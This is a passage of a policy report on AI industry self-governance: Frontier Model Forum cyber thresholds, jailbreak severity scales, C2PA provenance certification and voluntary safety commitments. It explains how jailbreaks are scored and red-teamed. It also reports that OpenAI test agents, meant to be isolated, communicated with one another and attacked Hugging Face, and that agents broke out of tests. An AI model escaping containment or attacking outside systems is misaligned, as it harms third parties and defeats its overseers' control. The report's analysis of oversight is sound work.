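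The report's claim of consensus on cybersecurity is less well supported than its claim for biology. The FMF says that the frameworks typically contain variations on two thresholds, one for significantly helping people with little cybersecurity skill carry out sophisticated attacks and one for carrying out a whole attack without human help. The members' own wording, which the report quotes as of January 2026, supports the automation threshold much better than the one about novices. Meta's list begins with the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to automation. Only Microsoft mentions low-skilled attackers. Amazon's threshold concerns someone of moderate skill, and Google DeepMind's doesn't describe the attacker.

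The FMF also attributes this consensus to "the cybersecurity community", although it based the report on discussions among its own member companies. The biosafety brief drew on a wider group. An official who wants to cite the cyber thresholds as the profession's view should first check with security experts outside the six companies.

The FMF listed nine public benchmarks that members had cited in their own documents, but it did not try to choose a standard set. Seven of them had each been cited by only one member. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all cited SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model repairs ordinary software. Ten days after the report came out, OpenAI said this benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability and wanted to retire it, The Decoder reported. The FMF had warned that benchmarks in general can have this problem, because models may have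 seen the answers in training or may score too highly for a test to distinguish between them.

Results from hacking exercises are also hard to compare between companies. Testers give the model tools and instructions to bring out the most it can do, and each company does this in its own way. If one company's model solves 40% of the exercises and another's solves 60%, the difference may come from the models or from how hard the testers tried. The FMF recognises this problem and lists common tests and methods as future work.

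The FMF describes the available safeguards and says explicitly that it is not prescribing a combination. The options include training a model to refuse, screening requests and answers, releasing a model in stages, and giving vetted defenders more access than the public. It also notes drawbacks; for example, a small organisation may lack the staff to get through the vetting and so lose access to a tool it needs for its own defence.

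The FMF gives firmer advice on checking that the safeguards work. Red teams, testers who play the attacker, should try to defeat the complete system as customers will use it, because parts that work separately may fail together. They need skill in both AI and computer security. The FMF also suggests testing over several turns of conversation. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in practice, so this suggestion deserves more weight than the FMF gave it.

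Each company also decides for itself what counts as a well-protected target. Meta gives the example of a network that has up-to-date software and requires more than a password to log in. OpenAI refers to "reasonably hardened" targets. The Frontier Model Forum says it may be necessary to agree on what good security means here, and this looks like one of the easier problems to solve. Members could publish a description of one test network, including the software versions, and report whether their models can break into it.

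The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, assesses developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index's outside reviewers asked OpenAI for measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce, and for a commitment to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. The FMF's documents help with measurement, but its members haven't asked it to enforce anything. The FMF acknowledges that the companies' experts cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, and that officials, security specialists and others need a part in that decision.

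### Scoring jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a repeatable way of getting an AI model to give help that its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks produce little of practical use, while others could assist a serious attack. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that was narrow in scope. Developers and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was.

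In July 2026, with Fable 5 available again, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks. An assessor scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The sum of the four scores gives a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

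If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, scoring stops and the level is 0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the level when they think the sum understates the danger, for instance because the developer will need a long time to fix the problem, but they may not lower it. This limits a developer's ability to reduce its own rating, although it could still give low scores at the start.

Anthropic had an interest in how the scale was designed. The scale scores narrow jailbreaks lower for breadth, and the government had acted against Anthropic's own model over a jailbreak that was reportedly narrow. But the draft also lets assessors raise the level of a narrow jailbreak that has a severe result, such as revealing an unknown flaw in widely used software.

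In Anthropic's draft, the baseline for rating a jailbreak changes as other tools improve. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, Anthropic would have rated the jailbreak as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even with identical model behaviour, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

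The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) released version 1.0 of its own jailbreak rating scale in November 2026. Officials from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised it in the FMF's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Meta, the sixth member, did not supply a statement. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* found the scale strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm how much Anthropic had contributed.

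The FMF's scale has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope together measure severity. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery together measure likelihood. Tom's Hardware describes the ends of each scale as follows:

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Roughly what the model could do with no safeguards |
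| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to keep steering the model | A novice can start an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The assessor adds the severity and likelihood scores to reach a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for that rating, so the other scores can't move it far from the capability gain.

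A hypothetical jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery has a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 1, for a total of 5 out of 12. Another that scores 0 for capability gain and 3 for everything else has a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 6, for a total of 9.

Adding up the scores makes the second jailbreak look much worse, but the rule on capability gain reverses the order. The second jailbreak is public, simple and versatile, but it stays at the bottom of the scale because it gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get. The first is hard to find and use, but its high capability gain keeps its rating above what its low likelihood would suggest. A security team with time to fix only one should fix the first. The FMF adds that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should handle such cases through their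 usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

Without that rule, adding scores would be a crude way to measure risk. A very dangerous jailbreak that almost nobody could find might receive the same total as a mild one that everybody knew about, although the two call for different responses. Developers should report the separate severity and likelihood scores alongside the final rating to preserve this distinction.

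The moving baseline works well for deciding what to fix, because blocking a request achieves little when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But it would be a misleading measure of how dangerous AI has become overall. If one company released a powerful model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of its competitors' models would score lower, even though attackers would be better equipped. The FMF had raised the same problem about biological thresholds in 2025.

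Capability gain is also hard for outsiders to score. To judge whether a jailbreak deserves a 3, an assessor needs to know what the model could do without safeguards, and usually only its developer can run that version. Developers may therefore end up rating jailbreaks of their own products. AI Frontiers criticised this arrangement in August 2026, describing developers who graded researchers' reports by opaque rules and disputed their severity. A published scale at least gives researchers a basis for contesting a rating, if the developer tells them each score and the reason for it.

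Nobody yet knows whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak the same rating. The Frontier Model Forum says it will keep testing this and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. In a simple trial, assessors at several companies and some independent researchers would score the same 30 jailbreaks without consulting one another. If their scores often differed by more than one level, companies could not safely compare their ratings.

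Even if assessors apply the scale consistently and agree on ratings, they could all be wrong. To check accuracy, researchers would have to compare the ratings with what attackers later managed to do, which takes time and requires companies to admit when attackers succeeded. Tom's Hardware reported that the FMF advises against relying on the scale for now.

Anyone may comment on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026, before the scale is settled. The FMF's cyber report, by contrast, only gives an email address for feedback. The FMF will review the comments on the scale in consultation with its members and include what it considers relevant in a new version. The members still have the final say on a scale that will rate failures in their own products.

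### Warnings between members

On 28 March 2025 the FMF announced an information-sharing agreement for information that cannot wait for a report. A company that learns of a weakness in another member's model can check its own for the same fault. Security staff who are warned about a threat, such as a group trying to steal a model, know what to look for. News of a dangerous capability, the third category the agreement covers, helps other companies decide what to test, but it also shows them how far a competitor has got, so companies probably find it the hardest to share.

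The agreement is between members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), so a smaller developer, a university or a company that uses one of their models has no right to the warnings, even if the same weakness affects it. The FMF acknowledges that trusted channels are hard to build, especially between companies and governments or across borders, and that privacy, law and commercial secrecy limit what people will share.

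Ten days before it announced the agreement, the FMF addressed the related problem of how openly to publish the results of biological safety tests. Detailed results help other researchers but may also draw attackers' attention to what a model can do. The FMF's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore sorts the information into three tiers, starting with what the general public should see.

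The Frontier Model Forum published a progress update on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities on 16 February 2026, and an issue brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response on 12 May. A warning to another developer helps it protect its model, but an incident report also has to reach the people harmed and any authority that might need to act.

Two months after that brief, from 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities. METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had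 communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI could not have warned other companies about its own agents under the FMF's agreement before 20 July, because it did not yet know about the problem. Hugging Face, the victim, had already gone public by then. It was not an FMF member, so it had no claim to a warning under the agreement at any stage. The exchange could have been most useful after 20 July, when the other members needed to check whether their own test environments had the same fault. The public dates don't show whether OpenAI alerted them privately. To judge the exchange, outsiders would need to know when a member sent a warning, who received it and whether the recipients changed anything. The FMF could publish this without revealing how an attack worked.

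The attack also exposed an assumption in the Frontier Model Forum's February report on cyber risks, which described hacking exercises as taking place in isolated, strictly controlled environments. The limitations it listed for these exercises all concerned the accuracy of the results, such as artificial instructions and answers that a model had already seen. The Jailbreak Rating Framework doesn't cover this kind of attack either. It rates the techniques that people use to get past a model's safeguards, but these agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI itself was running.

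## Certifying provenance tools and testing whether the labels reach the public

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), C2PA checks whether products follow its rules, through the C2PA Conformance Program. The programme takes applications from makers of "generator products", such as cameras and editing programs that write manifests, and "validator products", which check the manifests. It also approves certificate authorities, the companies that issue signing certificates.

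A C2PA listing gives a newsroom some confidence in the tool that signed a picture. Readers benefit only if the website where they see the picture keeps the manifest and shows a label, and the site's operator decides whether to do that.

### What an applicant submits

Suppose a small company makes a phone app for press photographers and wants checking tools to trust its signatures. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the company fills in a form to express interest, signs a legal agreement with C2PA, and sends diagrams and documents as evidence. Programme staff then work through any questions with the company.

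The most demanding document describes the app's security, and C2PA supplies a template for it. Anyone with the app's private key could sign in its name, so the company has to explain how it generates and stores its keys, which outside systems the app relies on, and how it prevents misuse. A company that makes a checking tool instead has to show that the tool gives correct results under the specification.

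If C2PA approves the app, it adds the app to a public list and issues a conformance letter, which the company takes to a certificate authority. SSL.com, an approved authority, says in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that it then confirms the company legally exists and ties the certificate to the approved product.

### What the assurance levels mean

C2PA has two assurance levels, and Level 1 has more flexible requirements. Level 2 requires the product to keep its key in secure hardware and the device to provide fresh evidence of its condition when it requests a certificate. C2PA sets the highest level a product can reach, but an individual copy may receive a lower one. The photographers' app might earn Level 2 on a phone with a secure chip and Level 1 on a phone without one.

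The certificate records the level, so a checking tool could show readers whether a signature came from a well-protected device. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, or at least mark weaker ones clearly. It concludes that an ordinary offline camera cannot produce high-confidence results unless its maker builds in a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware.

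### Who decides

C2PA's steering committee has final authority over the programme, and a Conformance Task Force runs it. Scott Perry, a consultant who helped design the programme, described this arrangement in a May 2025 talk, which Trust over IP summarised in *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). He said applicants would at first vouch for themselves, because C2PA did not yet have a way to hold them to the specification. C2PA planned to add independent assessment and product-testing software later, and to increase the number of levels to four.

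The task force's co-chairs have included Yogesh Deshpande of Arm and Sherif Hanna of Google. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach Level 2, the highest level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. A rival that failed to reach Level 2 would reasonably want to know whether a Google employee had taken part in that decision or the one on the Pixel, though none of this shows that Google received favourable treatment. Such a company could complain through the mediation and dispute resolution provided for in the legal agreements.

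### The change of trust lists

C2PA soft-launched the programme in June 2025 at a conference in New York. Until then, verification tools had relied on an interim trust list. A company could buy a certificate from any authority and ask C2PA to add it to that list without having its product examined. Wondrasek (2026) reports in *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* that the security researcher Neal Krawetz found such a certificate cost $289.

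C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, so nobody can add to it or update it. A conforming product now needs a certificate from an authority on the official trust list. C2PA still counts a file as valid under the old system if the maker signed it before the old certificate expired. But checking tools may ignore the interim list, and those that use it must show which list a signature relies on.

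A certificate authority joins the official list by meeting C2PA's certificate policy, which sets rules for issuing certificates and for the products that use them. C2PA keeps a second list for time-stamping services.

The move away from the interim trust list was untidy. After the freeze, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page still described C2PA's public Verify site as using the interim list. If so, the site could fail to recognise a picture from a newly approved product. SSL.com's *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026), a press release of 18 February, called the company the first publicly trusted authority to offer production certificates. If that is right, manufacturers that depended on a commercial authority could not buy one for the first seven weeks of the year.

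### Who is on the register

C2PA keeps a current list of its approved products and authorities in an online register, the Conformance Explorer, which it updates as new applicants pass. According to public announcements, the trust list includes at least three authorities: SSL.com, DigiCert (2025), which had announced its place by November 2025, and Tauth Labs (2026), which followed in January 2026. Researchers who tested C2PA in spring 2026 named four approved products: Google's Pixel 10 Pro and the checking tools Adobe Inspect, Verifieddit and ProofMode Verify.

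The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reported more than 6,000 members, but that figure doesn't count certified products, because a company can join without making any product that signs or checks files. A buyer who wants a camera with trusted signatures can check whether the register lists the exact model.

### What listing costs

C2PA leaves certificate prices to the authorities. In his 2025 talk Perry also mentioned plans for a fee structure for the programme itself.

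Since June 2026, SSL.com has offered approved products one free Level 1 certificate, valid for a year. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, its chief executive, Grove, argued that prices set for large companies would shut out small teams. SSL.com also sells a premium service, so the free certificate helps it find customers. Grove put the free allowance of time-stamps at 10,000 a year, while the company's *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document* lists 2,500. A small agency signing 200 pictures a day would use up the larger allowance in 50 days and the smaller in less than two weeks.

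The certificate probably costs little compared with the staff time needed to write the security document, review the legal agreement and update the product when the specification changes. Shanley (2026), in *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, similarly describes conformance as an ongoing commitment. Shanley's employer, DigiCert, sells a service that does this work for customers, but the list of tasks is accurate enough.

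### How Nikon's signatures failed

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Photographers requested a certificate through Nikon's online service and loaded it onto the camera. Within about a week, a photographer known online as Horshack had got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera had accepted an image from elsewhere and signed the result as a photo it had taken, so he did not have to break the cryptography.

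Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reprinted the company's suspension notice the next day. About two weeks later, Nikon told registered users that it had revoked every certificate issued since the launch. As a result, photographers could no longer use the credentials on their genuine pictures to prove where they came from.

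PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) noted that the repair also depended on the makers of checking tools. Revoking a certificate has no effect in a tool that doesn't check for revocation, and C2PA makes that check optional. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues examined one of the forged pictures in April 2026. Adobe Inspect still reported its signature as valid, although Adobe had had months to act on the revocation. Verifieddit reported the signature as invalid, and neither tool mentioned the revocation. The researchers dated the revocation to November 2025, but Nikon had announced it in September.

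C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. Under its rules, a tool checks by asking the certificate authority about a single certificate, which reveals to the authority that somebody is looking at a picture signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues propose letting tools download the complete list of revoked certificates instead, so that the authority could not tell which one the reader was checking. C2PA's specification currently forbids that method. The proposal seems clearly better, since it protects the reader's privacy without leaving forgeries marked as valid.

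A time-stamped signature can remain valid after its certificate is revoked, because the stamp proves that the signature came first. The Content Authenticity Initiative presents this as an advantage, and it is sensible when a company retires an old key. But if the certificate was revoked because the camera itself was at fault, a forgery signed before the revocation could also remain valid.

In March 2026, Wondrasek wrote in *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* that Nikon had not restored the service. He writes for a software company's blog, so his account is weaker evidence than a notice from Nikon. If he is right, a feature that had worked for about nine days was out of use for at least six months.

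### What certification does not check

Manufacturers describe their own safeguards against abuse on the application form, so a flaw their engineers haven't noticed, like Nikon's, won't appear there. Someone who spent a week trying to trick the camera would have had a much better chance of finding it, as Horshack did.

C2PA says publicly that it vets products against stringent requirements. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, certification rests largely on the applicant's own statements, and nobody examines how the product works or reads its source code. They also found that the programme sets no security requirements for tools that check provenance. Both accounts can be true if the vetting is mainly a review of documents.

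The researchers found other problems in approved products. The Pixel 10 Pro stored a photograph's location in a part of the file that the signature did not protect. When they changed the location, ProofMode Verify displayed the false one without a warning. They also replaced trusted time-stamps without the tools detecting the change. One picture from a pilot by Arizona's secretary of state passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file was unaltered. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months, longer than that credential lasted.

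Krawetz has criticised C2PA for years, and another of the researchers works for the US National Security Agency. The study's conclusion that C2PA meets none of its security goals is harsh, since the C2PA check still detects ordinary changes to a picture's pixels. But anyone can repeat the test in which two approved tools disagreed about the same file, and that result is damaging for a programme meant to guarantee consistency. Google adopted some of the team's suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

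### Small makers, open-source tools and journalists at risk

Checking tools will not treat an unlisted product's signatures as trusted. This is a particular problem for open-source programs that sign files, because anyone can read and rebuild them, so their developers cannot hide a signing key inside. A developer can keep the key on a server instead, but then has to pay for the server, and photographers have to send it at least a hash of each picture. Checking tools are easier to get listed because they need no private key, and the open-source project ProofMode got its checking tool approved.

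C2PA's certificates leave out the photographer's name, but the manufacturer may still know it. Nikon's users had to register for certificates, which is how the company could email them about the revocation. A government with power over a manufacturer could demand its registration records.

A photographer can also send her original to a newsroom, which checks the camera's signature, removes anything that identifies her and publishes the picture under its own signature. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, keeps a list of verified publishers for this purpose. Its November 2026 policy requires a publisher to have a credential from IPTC and, normally, a certificate from one of five named authorities. The certificate must belong to that publisher alone. If a software supplier used one certificate for 50 clients, listing it would make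 all 50 verified publishers.

IPTC requires the authorities to confirm that a publisher is a real organisation registered in a supported jurisdiction. This is easy for a newspaper with a legal department to show, but an underground outlet, or one whose government has cancelled its registration, may not be able to. Reporters at such outlets often have the greatest need to prove that their pictures are genuine. IPTC calls its requirements potentially restrictive and expects to change them after feedback.

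Camera makers also sell or supply verification directly. Canon (2026) designed its system for newsrooms, but by December 2026 Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* was open to individual photographers, for still images only. Sony says its system can tell whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional scene or a flat screen.

### What happened when people uploaded marked files

Files can also lose their manifests outside websites. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a screenshot does not keep the manifest, and the blogger Goedecke gives the example of a picture that someone sends as a Facebook message and then downloads.

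In 2025, two news organisations tested what platforms showed their users. In October, The Washington Post uploaded one AI-generated video, made with OpenAI's Sora and carrying Content Credentials, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, in a notice in the video's description. With a single video, the true disclosure rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1% and 50%.

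Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a much larger audit, publishing 516 posts of AI-generated images and video on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled roughly 155 of them (30%). The audit is better evidence of what users see, but a less direct test of provenance metadata, because platforms can also identify AI content through watermarks or their own detectors. Neither test measured how platforms treat genuine photographs signed by a camera.

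The platforms' own figures are hard to compare with these. When TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that the company had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total combined Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own labels. TikTok did not say how many AI-generated items it had missed, so the total does not show what share it labelled.

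Goedecke thinks cost discourages platforms from keeping manifests, because each one can add tens or hundreds of kilobytes. At 100 kilobytes each, manifests for a billion pictures would take up 100 terabytes, which is a lot for a small website but modest for a company that stores video for the whole world. Sending them to every viewer would cost more than storing them, but a platform could store each manifest separately and send it only to people who click on the label.

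### The chance that a credential reaches a reader

A reader sees a credential only if somebody attaches it, the platform keeps or reads it, and the platform displays a label. The two tests measured the last two steps together and found success rates of 12.5% and 30%.

The first step depends on the kind of file. Wondrasek, crediting the Reuters Institute, writes that fewer than 1% of news images and videos carry C2PA data. He does not explain the count, so the calculation below is only a rough guide. It assumes that 1% of 1,000 news pictures have credentials and that platforms treat them as they treated the AI files in the tests.

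| Situation | Pictures with a credential | Pictures with a label that readers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Today's rates | 10 | 1 to 3 |
| Every news picture has a credential, platforms unchanged | 1,000 | 125 to 300 |
| Every platform shows a label, signing unchanged | 10 | 10 |

At today's rates, a news picture has at best about a 0.1% to 0.3% chance of reaching a reader with its label. The true figure is probably lower, because the tests looked at how platforms label AI content, and platforms have less reason to label real photographs.

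For news pictures the larger obstacle is that hardly anyone signs them, so better platforms alone would raise the result only to 1%. When an AI generator signs everything it makes, nearly all the losses happen on the platforms. Signing could grow quickly if phones do it automatically. Wondrasek reports that the Pixel 10 signs every photograph by default, whereas Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs only pictures that someone made or edited with generative AI.

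C2PA can make signing cheaper and more secure, and it can require approved tools to check for revoked certificates. It cannot make a website keep a manifest, because a website doesn't need a C2PA listing to accept uploads. Each platform decides whether to keep manifests unless a law requires it to.

Yet companies that run these platforms also help run C2PA. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Instagram and Facebook, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. Now that TikTok has joined the steering committee, companies on it own four of the five platforms in Indicator's audit. The committee could make preserving manifests a condition of holding a seat. Several of these companies could also start letting users download the complete manifest, as Young and colleagues recommended, without waiting for a new version of the specification.

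### Whether people understand the labels

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues from the University of Washington and Adobe report one of the few experiments on provenance information itself. They showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain. When provenance details revealed that somebody had combined several images, participants often became more doubtful of deceptive posts, which is the result C2PA hopes for. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest posts, confusing the reliability of the record with the truth of the picture.

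Labels that say "AI-generated" can cause a similar confusion. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the same two countries. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". Participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. The study used text, so the effect may differ for photographs.

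These results strengthen the worry that a bare "AI" badge will make readers dismiss a genuine photograph that has had only a minor edit. Young and colleagues suggested that verification sites show which parts of a picture were edited, and asked C2PA to press for display standards based on research.

In both experiments the researchers showed participants the label directly, whereas YouTube put its notice about the Post's video in a description that many viewers never open. Wondrasek describes public engagement with Content Credentials as very low but gives no rate. A platform could easily measure engagement by counting how many of the people who see a label open it, and C2PA could ask the platforms on its steering committee to publish that number.

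## Turning voluntary commitments into practice and checking that they are kept

C2PA cannot make a website keep a manifest, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) cannot make a developer test a model. Governments have instead asked companies to promise publicly to do these things. The consortia's standards define what keeping these voluntary commitments means, and the commitments give rival companies a reason to fund the work of writing the standards.

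### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. According to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), the companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The second promise in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was that each company would "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards. Five days later, four of the seven companies announced the FMF, which gave them an immediate way to keep that promise. The companies had probably planned the promise and the FMF together. The FMF published *What is Red Teaming?* that October and its first advice on safety evaluations in July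 2024, a year after the companies had promised to test their models.

The fifth promise was to develop provenance records, watermarks or both for AI-generated sound and pictures. These should identify the service or model that made the file but need not identify the user. The companies could already use C2PA's first specification, published in January 2022.

The White House text contained no deadlines. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so it would not have covered a new model that was only as powerful as GPT-4. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

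The text also specified no consequences for a company that broke a promise. KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* reported that Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, acknowledged this but said the government would "use every lever" it had.

### The Munich accord on elections

Technology companies announced the second agreement at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. It dealt with convincing AI fakes of candidates and election officials, and with AI-generated falsehoods about when, where and how to vote. The law firm Baker McKenzie's notice *Global* lists 20 original signatories, including Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* later listed 27.

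The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) uses cautious wording on provenance. The companies set themselves the goal of attaching provenance signals "where appropriate and technically feasible". To meet it, they would work toward attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI content. They gave C2PA's standard and Google's SynthID watermark as examples of suitable methods, so signatories could use either or another method. The accord excluded research demonstrations and models meant mainly for business customers.

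Naming C2PA helped establish it as the usual choice, but some signatories had already chosen it. Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation* noted that Meta, OpenAI and Google had announced labels based on C2PA's standards a week earlier. The article called the commitments mostly symbolic and said they lacked any tools for accountability.

The companies' commitments applied only "through 2024". One of their seven goals was to evaluate the results together, but none of the eight steps required a joint report. In February 2025 the conference helped to organise a roundtable of 25 people from companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the accord. The Washington Post and Indicator tested platform labels later that year, after the commitments had ended, so the poor results can't prove that any company broke the accord.

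### The Seoul commitments and the first frontier AI frameworks

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Besides the large American companies, they included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Four more signed later.

These promises were more specific. Each company agreed to publish a frontier AI framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or release the model.

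The Frontier Model Forum published *Components of Safety Frameworks* on 8 November 2024, three months before the deadline, and its brief on thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened. Its longer technical reports came out between April and August 2025. Members therefore had an outline before the deadline, but the detailed advice came after they had published their first frameworks.

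In its 2026 cyber report, the Frontier Model Forum described the usual contents of a framework as in line with the Seoul commitments, and said that all six members had published one covering advanced cyber threats. The arrangement's weakness is that the governments at Seoul left each company to define "intolerable", and the Forum, whose members had made those commitments, wrote the advice on how to define it.

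### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, pledging to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

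Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence over the technology's development. It also argued that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on its models' risks.

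The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and won credit for it. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which contain no exception for a close competitor. OpenAI had moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

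The change made Anthropic's policy easier for outsiders to track through regular reports, but less demanding in the one situation where complying would have hurt the company most. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, it did so voluntarily and could set its own terms.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed the one-page Accord on 29 September 2026 with executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control:

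- The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

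The clause on hacking answers that summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it is not legally binding, provides for no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. The article adds that the Accord doesn't specify what auditors must test or who they will be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also found no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices.

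On 3 December the companies gave the White House a timetable, Reuters reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies have settled the minimum standards they are supposed to meet.

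The FMF is the obvious body to write that minimum, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is an obvious starting point on auditors. But only four of the six signatories are FMF members. Nvidia and xAI are not, while Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign. The signatories must either use the FMF's work without all having a vote on it, wait for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), or start another consortium under the Accord.

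*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Accord has more force than its wording suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that breaks its public promises. The institute also welcomes companies' freedom to choose an auditor without government licensing. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date is easy to enforce this way because it is clear whether the company kept it, but a promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce. The institute itself asks who would decide what "robust" means, whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and what would happen if a new developer refused to sign.

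| Commitment | Signatories | Main wording | Deadline | Consortium document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, then 16 | Join a forum for shared safety standards; develop marks for AI-generated sound and pictures | None | FMF briefs on testing; C2PA specification |
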